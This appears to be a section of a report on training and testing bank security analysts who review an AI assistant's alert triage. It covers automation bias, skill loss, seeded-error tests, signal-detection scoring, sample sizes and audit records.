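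Those studies mostly concerned clinical skills, such as surgery and resuscitation, not rejecting a machine's advice. The CyberAlly exercises were closer to a bank's work, but they did not measure whether defenders became better at catching the assistant's mistakes.

Exercises can also teach staff to defer to the AI if it is always right. At least one of the AI's important recommendations should be wrong, and staff should not know in advance which one. The exercise should also include some correct recommendations that look strange, or staff may learn that rejecting the AI is always right.

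### How one security team started using an AI assistant

At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, two researchers joined as first-tier analysts, learned the work and used the AI assistant on their own tickets until they felt comfortable relying on it. They then offered it only to colleagues whom the SOC's managers judged more experienced, to reduce the risk of analysts overlooking wrong output. All of these colleagues had worked there for at least six months.

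The researchers briefed these analysts on the assistant's capabilities, its limitations and the data it could access. They told the analysts to treat its output as decision support, not as an authoritative judgement, and stayed available to answer questions. The analysts could choose whether to use the assistant.

During the first four weeks, the assistant handled about 1.4% of the team's tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted. In the final four weeks, the assistant handled 48% of tickets. Because the language model could not create images, a screenshot was good evidence that a lookup had happened, but it could not show that the assistant had chosen the right lookup or understood the result.

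The analysts could also rewrite the assistant's instructions. When they used their own version, a typical final report kept 98% of the assistant's draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign of growing trust, but the figures would look the same if the assistant had become more accurate or had merely adopted the analysts' preferred style, or if the analysts had stopped reading closely.

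None of this shows whether the briefing worked. Every analyst received it, nobody tested their ability to catch errors before or after it, and the researchers planted no wrong answers. The analysts could also ask the assistant's builders for help. Banstola and colleagues note that the analysts noticed some mistakes, including an invented domain, and see this as evidence of vigilance. They add that using an unofficial tool at their own risk may have made the analysts careful. In a bank, management would have approved the tool, so staff might be less suspicious.

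### Losing skills, and never learning them

A reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation only if she can still do some of the work herself. Near the end of the university study, less than four months after the assistant became available, the analyst who had handled the most tickets with it told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The remark doesn't prove that the analyst had lost any skill, but someone who never works without the assistant could.

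Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off more and more of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who had kept following the flight in their heads while the automation was on seemed to do better.

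If analysts are similar, they will probably remember how to write a search query. They are more likely to lose the habit of asking what should be in the logs and noticing when it is missing, which is the skill they most need to catch the AI's mistakes.

A study of endoscopists suggests that such a decline could happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

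This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. The result is still worrying because the doctors had years of experience and the drop appeared within months.

New staff may never learn the skill at all. In an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, students with a standard chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

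Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in 2026. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Developers who used the AI to ask for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

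A junior analyst who starts with finished drafts from an AI assistant may close tickets quickly in her first month but still be unable to tell when a draft is wrong after a year. It would be safer to give new analysts an assistant that answers questions about a log but does not provide a verdict.

Working regularly without AI takes less extra time than it might seem. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an earlier stage of the university project, in which two researchers processed eight real tickets both by hand and with the assistant. The four tickets they started by hand took an average of about 16 minutes, and the four they started with the assistant took about 10. Because the two groups were small and contained different tickets, the six-minute difference is only a rough estimate of the extra time per ticket. At that rate, an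 analyst who handles 18 alerts in a shift would need about 1.8 extra hours to do them all without the assistant.

### How far the evidence applies to security analysts

The Berlin simulation resembles triage more closely than its subject suggests, because participants used an automated aid that was usually right, needed extra clicks to see the evidence, and had other tasks to do at the same time. The basic finding, that people check more carefully after the aid has failed them, seems likely to hold for bank analysts too.

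The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. In the simulation, two to four readings were usually enough to show whether a diagnosis was wrong, while a security analyst may search for half an hour and remain unsure. The simulated aid also failed at random from the participant's point of view, whereas an attacker would try to make the AI fail in a way the analyst had never practised. Finally, the participants were students in a two-hour experiment, but a working analyst may have spent the previous year approving thousands of correct recommendations.

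The doctors in the ChatGPT trials are closer to bank analysts in other respects. They were professionals who read fluent advice from a language model and could choose whether to use it. But they worked on written cases, with no patient waiting and no queue. Faulty advice was also far more common than it would be with a good triage system. Half of the cases in the affected group had errors in the advice, which should have made the errors easier to suspect.

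Studies of pilots, endoscopists, students and programmers point fairly consistently to skill loss, although they measured very different skills. A bank can justify a monthly practice shift without knowing the exact rate of decline, because the shift costs little and the bank will need people who can work by hand if the AI has to be switched off.

### A sample programme for three roles

The programme below is for the invented bank. An alert analyst reviews individual recommendations, an incident lead runs the response to a serious attack, and an accountable manager is responsible for the AI system and sets its limits. The last column shows which parts are based on trials, though even for those parts the pass marks and intervals are based on judgement.

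| Role | Exercise | Pass criterion | How often | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert analyst | Trace the claims in three AI summaries to the logs | Finds every unsupported claim on which the proposed action depends | Before she can approve actions, and after a major change to the AI | Judgement |
| Alert analyst | Review 20 past alerts on which the AI's draft is wrong five times, with feedback after each | Catches at least four errors and rejects no more than two correct drafts, on two different sets | Before she can approve actions, then every three months | Trials with engineering students |
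| Alert analyst | Sort ten past alerts, five of them real attacks, with feedback after each | None, because this is practice | Weekly, at the start of a shift | Laboratory experiments on luggage searches |
| Alert analyst | Write a provisional note before opening the AI's draft | The software records the note first | Before any action that is hard to reverse | Trials with online participants and radiologists, with mixed results |
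| Alert analyst | Work one shift with the AI's drafts and scores hidden | A senior analyst finds no serious mistake in a sample of her cases | Monthly | Judgement, informed by studies of skill loss |
| Incident lead | Handle a simulated attack in which an agent isolates the wrong machines | Halts the agent within five minutes of the second wrong isolation, and tests it before restarting | Twice a year | Judgement, with indirect support from medicine |
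| Incident lead | Run the team for an hour with the AI switched off | The team reviews critical systems first and lists every alert it has not examined | Yearly | Judgement |
| Accountable manager | Complete one set of the analysts' 20 alerts | None, but she discusses her mistakes with the team | Yearly | Judgement |
| Accountable manager | Assess a month of records in which reviewers accepted 98% of recommendations | Asks how often the AI was wrong, and works out how many minutes reviewers had for each case | Yearly | Judgement |
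| Accountable manager | Judge two mistaken stops from the analysts' notes, before learning how the cases ended | Bases her decision only on what the analyst knew at the time | Yearly | Judgement |

The five errors in each set of 20 alerts should be a mix. Two could be attacks that the AI wrongly closed, and two could be harmless cases that it called malicious. In the fifth, the AI might identify the attack correctly but propose an action that would stop the bank's payments. For each rejection, the analyst has to name the evidence for it. The limit on rejecting correct drafts prevents her from passing by rejecting everything.

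One set of alerts is too small to be a reliable test. An analyst who catches only half of such errors has a 19% chance of catching at least four out of five. Her chance of doing so on two sets is less than 4%, while an analyst who catches 90% of errors has an 84% chance of passing both. Someone who fails should practise again with a colleague and let other people approve high-impact actions in the meantime. She should not be disciplined, or staff will share the answers.

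New analysts should spend their first two months investigating alerts without the AI's verdicts. They could use the AI to explain an unfamiliar command, but not to decide the case. This recommendation rests on judgement, although the experiments with students and programmers support it.

On the monthly shift without drafts, the AI can still sort the queue, so a dangerous alert does not wait longer than usual. Once the analyst has recorded her verdict, the software can show her the hidden draft as feedback, and a colleague can review any case where her verdict differs from the draft, which gives the customer a second check.

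Refreshers are the least certain part of the programme. In the Berlin experiment, the benefit of an early failure may have shrunk after 20 correct diagnoses. An analyst who reviews 18 alerts a day could see that many correct recommendations in little more than a day. Weekly practice might therefore be too rare, though it might also be more than a professional needs. The bank should start with a weekly session and change the interval if analysts' results on the three-monthly sets get better or worse.

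For each analyst, the weekly practice would take about 15 hours a year at two minutes per alert, and the three-monthly sets about eight hours at three minutes per alert. The monthly shifts without drafts would add about 22 hours of extra investigation. For the bank's 17 analysts, the total is roughly 765 hours a year, or about half of one analyst's working time. If the bank does not add that time to the rota, analysts will have less time for their reviews.

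## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A bank cannot tell whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes just by tracking who finished training and how often each reviewer overrides the AI.

A completed course proves attendance, and perhaps a passed quiz. Faulty advice still misled the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan.

Override rates are based on real decisions, but they depend on the AI's accuracy as well as the reviewer's. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations and correctly reject 10. If the first team's AI made 10 mistakes and the second team's made 100, the first team caught every mistake and the second missed 90. Both teams have an override rate of 1%, so a manager could not tell them apart without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

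### Separating skill from suspicion

The bank therefore needs a set of recommendations whose correctness it has already established. It can then calculate two shares:

- *H* = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations
- *A* = right recommendations accepted / all right recommendations

The test needs to measure both the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers reject (*H*) and the share of correct outputs they accept (*A*), since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% on *H* and 0% on *A*. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias can make people discount an AI's output too heavily. A bank that tracked only *H* would reward reviewers for doing so.

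Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to reviewing AI recommendations. Its reviewers were language models, but the definitions work equally well for people. A hit is the rejection of a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is the rejection of a right one, so the false alarm rate *F* is 1 − *A*. The two quantities are:

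sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a *d′* of 0 rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often, and a higher *d′* means she distinguishes them better. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to reject recommendations, and a negative *c* means she rejects them readily.

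Because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, a reviewer's perfect score needs a small correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. Twenty catches out of 20 then count as 20.5/21, or about 98%.

In the example below, two reviewers each see the same 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong:

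| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 24 of 200 (12%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Right recommendations accepted | 172 of 180 (96%) | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Correct decisions | 188 of 200 (94%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.54 | 0.76 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.43 | 0.90 |

Reviewer B is right less often than someone who accepts every recommendation, who would be right 90% of the time. She is also more reluctant to reject than Reviewer A, but her main problem is that she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. Telling her to be more suspicious would mostly add false alarms. She probably needs practice finding the evidence.

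The kind of mistake people make can also change without affecting total accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present (their decision threshold, *c*, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI). People who explored the evidence without receiving a recommendation showed no significant shift in threshold, although they took longer (48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 for those given only a recommendation).

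If the same thing happened in a SOC, analysts could make as many mistakes as before but isolate more healthy machines and miss fewer attacks. The bank would need to know that, because the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. Knowledge of the task improved participants' sensitivity but had no detectable effect on their bias, so experienced analysts might be affected too.

The best value of *c* is not always zero. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that when the AI is more accurate than they are, they do best with a tendency to accept its advice. The paper also reverses the sign of *c*, so negative values mean a tendency to accept, and a bank should therefore record which convention it uses.

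### Projected threats in airport baggage scans

Airports have the same difficulty as banks. Real bombs almost never appear, so nobody can learn much from a screener's ordinary record. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag.

The screener has a limited time to respond. As Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the software then shows her whether she found or missed the projected threat. It also notifies her when she has reported a threat in a bag with no projected image.

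Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The average hit rate was 88% at the airport they studied, and earlier research found rates of about 80% to 90%.

Those figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the projected images, and they judged 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those in a bag or suitcase, where clutter hides the joins.

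The scores are still useful for comparison because screeners who find more projected threats also tend to do better on a separate certification test. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend that airports use *d′* and a related measure, *A′*, rather than the hit rate alone.

Realistic test cases are harder to create for a bank than for baggage screening. A baggage screener sees everything in one image, while an analyst may search five systems and phone a colleague, and any of these checks could reveal that the case is a test.

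### Injected attacks in a security operations centre

*SAIBERSOC* takes its method from the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, where physicists inject artificial signals to check that they would detect a real one. The software combines recordings of network traffic into a complete attack, changes the internet addresses to match the organisation's, and plays the result into the SOC's sensors. It can do this on the live network or on a separate copy. Because the software built the attack, it can check the analysts' report against the attack's known details.

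The designers tried the method on 124 master's students, who worked in 63 groups as first-tier analysts. The students had 50 minutes to find two attacks hidden in recorded traffic from a university network. About half the groups used the monitoring software's default rules. The others used the same rules minus 2,753 that produced alerts irrelevant to a university, such as rules about chat programs.

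| Groups that reported | Default rules | Irrelevant rules removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack | 57% | 71% |
| The attack that set off several high-priority alerts | 31% | 39% |
| The attack that set off one high-priority alert | 28% | 55% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, but it is a useful warning for anyone who scores reviewers. The researchers assigned the groups to the two versions at random, so the cluttered screen most likely caused the gap. A manager who saw only the 28% figure might have sent the analysts for training instead of simplifying the screen.

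The experiment also shows that results depend heavily on the scoring method. The software counted an attack as found if a group entered the exact addresses of the attacker and victim, so an apparent typing error counted as a miss. A group could also enter the right addresses without understanding the attack. Of the 26 groups that reported the quieter attack, only five identified the port scan (a search for open services) that began it.

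The students knew that at least one attack was coming, earned extra credit for finding one, and faced no penalty for false reports. More than two-thirds of their 162 reports were about something else. Working analysts have more experience but no such warning, so the percentages probably do not apply to a bank.

To test its reviewers, a bank has to plant an error in the AI's recommendation. If the bank injected an attack instead, the AI might close the attack before anyone saw it, and the bank would have tested only the AI.

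### How to plant an error safely

The safest source of test cases is the bank's own closed files. Suppose that last year a scrambled 2:10 a.m. command on a payments laptop turned out to be a real attack. The bank could turn that case into a seeded error in five steps:

1. Choose a fault the AI has actually made or plausibly could make. Here, the altered draft calls the command routine maintenance and recommends closing the alert. Two senior analysts agree on the right answer and on the evidence that proves it.
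2. Copy the alert and its logs, change the dates, and attach them to a decoy laptop that exists only in the bank's records. Put the case in the ordinary queue with the usual layout.
3. Block any real action. If the reviewer clicks "isolate", the response software recognises the case number, sends no command and returns the usual confirmation.
4. Reveal the test once she has decided. Show her the fault and the log entry that exposes it, whether or not she caught it.
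5. Sort the misses by type of fault, and use them to choose the next practice cases.

The bank should never falsify the draft on an open alert, because the alert might be a real attack and the test would help the attacker. The decoy laptop is a second safeguard, because if the block in step 3 fails, the command has no real machine to disconnect. A fraud test could similarly use a fictional customer with no money.

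Technical blocks do not cover everything a conscientious reviewer might do, such as phoning the laptop's owner, waking the incident manager or starting to draft a report to a regulator. A test controller should be on duty to answer the decoy owner's phone and to reveal the test before it reaches anyone outside the team. Staff should know that the programme exists, but they should treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test.

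The bank should also keep test cases out of the AI's training data and the SOC's ordinary statistics. Otherwise the AI might learn from the planted mistakes.

Planted errors can be used to measure only *H*. To measure *A*, the bank has to insert some old cases on which the AI was right, including a few where the right answer looks odd. It cannot use the rest of the live queue, because nobody has established which of those recommendations are correct.

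A bank needs to set its scoring rules before the first test. It could count an error as caught only if the reviewer rejects or changes the recommendation and names relevant evidence. It could separately record requests for more investigation and cases nobody reviewed.

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a reviewer has access to the relevant signs from whether she can detect them. If six analysts miss the same fault because the log that reveals it takes four minutes to load, the bank should fix the log search before it retrains anyone.

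### How many tests a bank needs

Suppose the invented bank's reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80%. Another 60 tests would probably give a slightly different result, so the bank should report a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 68% to 88%. A manager could reasonably tell the board that reviewers catch most errors of this kind, but not that they meet a 75% target.

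Detecting a change takes many more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each period is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the invented bank adds one seeded error a day to the 217 alerts its reviewers see, the tests take this long:

| Fall in the share caught | Tests needed in each period | Length of each period |
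|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 70% | About 290 | Nine and a half months |
| From 80% to 60% | About 79 | 11 weeks |
| From 80% to 50% | About 36 | Five weeks |

A small programme can therefore detect a collapse within weeks but not a gradual decline. If the bank only wants to know whether reviewers have fallen below a fixed standard of 80%, it needs about 137 tests to detect a true rate of 70%, because the standard has no sampling error.

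These figures assume that the tests are independent. If 30 of them contain the same fault, or one analyst takes half of them, the bank needs more tests.

Individual reviewers are much harder to assess. An analyst who handles 18 alerts a day would meet a seeded error about once every 12 working days, and would need about a year to complete 20. If she caught 16, the interval for her catch rate would run from 58% to 92%. The bank would need about 290 tests of each analyst, which would take 15 years, to distinguish reliably between one who catches 80% of errors and another who catches 70%.

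A ranking of the analysts by score would mostly reflect luck. Suppose all 17 analysts are equally good and each catches 80% of errors in the long run. After 20 tests each, there is a 79% chance that at least one has caught 13 or fewer errors, and a 70% chance that at least one has caught 19 or more. A manager who saw scores of 65% and 95% might well retrain the first analyst and promote the second.

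Very low scores are still informative, because an analyst who normally catches 80% of errors would catch 10 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 400 attempts. A score that low is a good reason to go through the cases with her.

### Objections to seeded errors

Staff may learn to recognise the tests, as some baggage screeners do, which can inflate their scores. A decoy laptop with only a few days of history, for example, would be easy to spot. If reviewers recognise a quarter of the tests and catch all of those, a score of 80% means they caught only about 73% of the rest. The bank can ask reviewers to mark any case they suspect is a test, before the software reveals the answer, and check how often they are right. It can also have independent analysts recheck a random sample of real decisions and compare the errors the analysts find with the planted ones.

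A more technical objection is that planting errors makes errors more common, so reviewers who expect them may become more willing to reject. For someone who weighs the costs perfectly, the best response bias is:

*c* = ln[(share right × cost of rejecting a right one) / (share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong one)] / *d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a reviewer has a *d′* of 2, and accepting a wrong recommendation does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a right one:

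| Recommendations that are wrong | Best *c* | Wrong ones she rejects | Right ones she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.69 | 62% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.34 | 74% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | −0.86 | 97% | 44% |

Her skill is the same in every row. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and the bank plants about the same number of errors, her measured catch rate could be 74%, when she would catch 62% without the tests. A classroom exercise with many errors would overstate her catch rate even more. This is a good reason to keep live tests rare and to report *d′*, which should change less than the share caught as errors become more common.

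The side effect may also be welcome, since airports project fake threats partly to counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. But the benefit may last only while the tests continue, so a bank that tests reviewers for three months and then stops should not assume that its result still holds.

Tests also take attention from real alerts. One 20-minute test a day uses less than 0.5% of the 72 hours the bank's analysts spend on reviews each day. Preparing the cases is likely to take more time. If a senior analyst spends two hours on each case and the bank uses it with five reviewers before retiring it, preparation averages 24 minutes a day.

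The bank should suspend the tests during a serious incident, but not just because the queue is long, since reviewers may miss the most errors then. Ndichu and colleagues define one sign of alert fatigue as the drop in analysts' accuracy from the start of a shift to a later point. The bank could look for this drop by spreading the tests evenly over the shift, although it would need to combine many months of results.

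Finally, managers may be tempted to punish analysts for low individual scores. If a poor score could cost an analyst her bonus, she has a reason to warn colleagues about a test or reject anything that looks unusual. Airports do attach consequences to individual scores, but they can test screeners far more often than once every 12 working days. With so few results per analyst, a bank should report team figures to management, show each analyst her own, and let only her trainer see both. A very low score should have the same consequences as failing a training set. Deliberately approving cases without reading them is misconduct, and the bank should investigate it separately, using other evidence.

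### Records for an auditor

The OCC does not require seeded errors, but its framework looks for evidence that controls keep working. Greenberg Traurig lists testing, independent challenge, audit and documentation among the sources of that evidence, and notes that some consequential or fast-changing uses may warrant more frequent audits. An auditor could judge the human check from these records:

| Record | What the auditor can check |
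|---|---|
| The test plan and scoring rules, with dates | Whether the bank changed the rules after seeing the results |
| Each planted error, its right answer and the proof | Whether the faults were realistic and the answers correct |
| The time, shift, reviewer and version of the AI for each test | Whether the tests covered nights, busy periods and recent updates |
| The reviewer's decision, stated reason and time taken | Whether she found the fault or rejected the case by luck |
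| Commands that the safety block intercepted | Whether any test could have affected a real system |
| Tests the bank cancelled or excluded, with reasons | Whether it removed embarrassing misses |
| Results for right and wrong recommendations, with intervals | Whether reviewers caught errors without rejecting everything |
| Errors found by rechecking real decisions | Whether the planted errors resemble the real ones |
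| Changes made after misses, and later results | Whether the bank fixed the causes |

The auditor also needs the AI's ordinary activity logs and a list of what the bank allows it to do. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's view that activity outside an approved purpose "may be treated as a control failure" even if the result looks reasonable. A reviewer who approves such an action has missed an error, even if the action stopped an attack.

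With these records, the auditor can pick ten tests at random, open the original logs and decide each case before looking at the bank's answer. She should include some of the tests the bank excluded. If the bank reports that reviewers caught the error in 48 of 60 tests (80%) but excluded 15 others in which they missed it, the real rate is 48 of 75, or 64%.

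## How much trained oversight reduces operational error

Training reviewers can reduce a bank's losses only if they then check the AI's recommendations more carefully, notice more of the wrong ones, and choose a better action in time to prevent harm. Researchers have measured the early steps in laboratories, but nobody appears to have published outcome data from a financial firm.

| Step | Best evidence from training trials | Whom researchers tested |
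|---|---|---|
| People check more | Students who had practised with a failing aid checked its readings more often | Engineering students |
| They accept fewer wrong recommendations | Fewer students followed a false diagnosis after experiencing a failure than after only a warning | Engineering students |
| The firm makes fewer harmful decisions | Apparently none from a working SOC or fraud team | Nobody |
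| The firm loses less money | Apparently none from a bank or insurer | Nobody |

Some banks may hold such figures privately, but the effect would be hard to measure anyway. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, notes that firms often learn whether a payment was fraudulent only later, through disputes or investigations, and that their own decisions affect what they can learn. If an analyst blocks a payment, for example, the bank may never find out whether it was genuine. A bank that trained its team in January and saw losses fall by June could not easily tell whether the cause was the training, a new fraud model or fewer fraud attempts.

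### A year at the invented bank

The invented bank's AI wrongly closes one real attack a day, or 365 a year. Reviewers can find some of these by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts. The number they miss is:

missed attacks = 365 × (1 − *s* × *h*)

Here *s* is the share of closed alerts that reviewers recheck, and *h* is their catch rate, the share of wrongly closed attacks in the sample that they recognise. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 50% to 80%, and each recheck takes two minutes:

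| Closed alerts rechecked | Attacks missed a year, 50% catch rate | Attacks missed a year, 80% catch rate | Difference | Hours of rechecking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 365 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 347 | 336 | 11 | 6 |
| 50% | 274 | 219 | 55 | 30 |
| All | 183 | 73 | 110 | 59 |

If the bank rechecks 10% of closures, training its reviewers prevents about 11 missed attacks a year. Rechecking half of the closures with untrained reviewers prevents 73. Training helps only with the closures that reviewers recheck, and a 10% sample leaves out nine out of ten wrong closures.

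Training still catches the first few attacks in fewer hours than a larger sample would. The sample training programme takes about 765 hours a year, or 70 hours for each of the 11 attacks. Expanding the sample from 10% to 50% takes about 8,700 hours, or 119 for each attack, and more if a proper recheck takes longer than two minutes.

The bank could also choose its sample better. The variable *s* is the share of wrongly closed attacks that end up in the sample, which matches the share of alerts sampled only if the sample is random. Suppose reviewers rechecked 10% of closures, concentrating on critical systems and unfamiliar software, and this sample contained half of the wrongly closed attacks. They would catch as many attacks as by rechecking half of all closures at random, with a fifth of the work. They would still need a small random sample to find mistakes where nobody expected them.

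Random rechecking becomes impractical when attacks are very rare. If the same 20 daily attacks were among 200,000 alerts, the AI would close about 180,000 alerts, and rechecking 10% of those would take 600 hours of work a day.

Training can prevent many more errors among the alerts that the AI escalates, because reviewers already look at all of them. If reviewers wrongly isolate a machine or freeze an account in 10% of the 198 harmless escalations each day, they make about 20 such mistakes a day. Halving that rate would prevent about 10 mistakes a day, or roughly 3,600 a year. Reducing it to 8% would prevent about four a day.

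The other 19 escalations are real attacks. If practice helped reviewers recognise 16 of them instead of 14, as in the earlier example, it would prevent 730 missed attacks a year. All these rates are assumptions, but they suggest that a bank should not judge training only by how many wrongly closed alerts it recovers.

Even a real improvement may not show up in the bank's accounts. Suppose five of the 365 wrongly closed attacks would each cost millions, and the others would do little damage. If the bank caught 11 more attacks a year, they would include one of the expensive ones about once every seven years, on average. Even then, the recheck might come too late if the intruder had already had a day to move through the network.

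### What the AI's verdict does to the catch rate

The assumed catch rates of 50% and 80% are close to those in an experiment with professional analysts, although that experiment did not test training. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's trial of its own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees have reported. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each sorted 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a second worked without AI. A third received the emails in the order the agent chose but did not know an agent was involved.

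Each set included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly classified as harmless. Analysts who could see that classification missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without AI missed 17%. The order of the emails may explain part of the gap, since analysts with the agent always saw these emails after the ones classified as malicious.

The analysts without AI caught more malicious emails, but they were not much better at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. They also called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% among analysts who saw the agent correctly clear them. Based on the groups' average results, sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.3 without AI and 1.2 with it, but response bias (*c*) differed much more, at about −0.3 without AI and 0.5 with it. Seeing the verdict seems mainly to have made analysts more reluctant to call an email malicious.

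Hiding the AI's verdict could therefore do more harm than good. If the invented bank's reviewers behaved like these analysts on a 10% sample of closures, hiding the verdict would catch about 11 more attacks a year and produce about 13,700 more false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did about 1,300 times as much harm as a false alarm. Real reviewers would probably raise fewer false alarms, because a fifth of the emails in the experiment were malicious. Training that raises the catch rate only by making people more suspicious would also produce more false alarms.

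Bono concludes that analysts should not review any emails the agent considers harmless. They would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes, and about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. This is a good argument for letting AI sort the queue. But if the agent closed a malicious email, no analyst would see it, so a bank should still recheck some of the agent's closures.

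### Critics of human oversight

Some critics think human review can make an organisation less careful. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies on overseeing government algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency might hesitate to adopt an unreliable algorithm, but feel safe using it because an official can overrule it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

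*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which keeping a person in the loop made participants more willing to use an automated system but made the decisions less accurate.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person in a SOC. Banstola and colleagues write that an analyst has to close the ticket and take responsibility for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information. If a manager gave one analyst all 217 escalations in a shift, the manager would deserve more of the blame for the resulting mistakes.

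Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias, but not that it can eliminate it, and he considers how much it can help an open empirical question. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm. A bank could adapt this by counting human review as a control only after its reviewers had caught enough errors planted to test them.

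An article in The Parliament Magazine is less pessimistic about oversight. It mentions drivers who took over when their autonomous cars were in danger and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But it reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, which is close to what Green wants. Both positions give a bank good reason to test its reviewers, but not to abandon review.

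### When people make the AI's decisions worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation of the results.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
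| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. For example, in one experiment, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. In a bird identification task, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

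This is a reason for a bank not to have staff decide every routine case again. The invented bank's AI is right about 1,782 of the 1,783 alerts it closes each day, and no reviewer is likely to match that. A reviewer may do better than the AI when she has information it lacks, such as which company is paying bonuses that day. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise suggest giving people and AI the parts of a task each does best, although only three of the experiments divided the work in advance.

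The meta-analysis is a limited guide to security decisions. It compares average performance on measures such as accuracy, but a bank might accept slightly lower accuracy to avoid one disastrous server shutdown. The bank also cannot know in advance whether the AI or the analyst will be better at judging a new kind of attack. The meta-analysis does not cover whether training reviewers changed the result.

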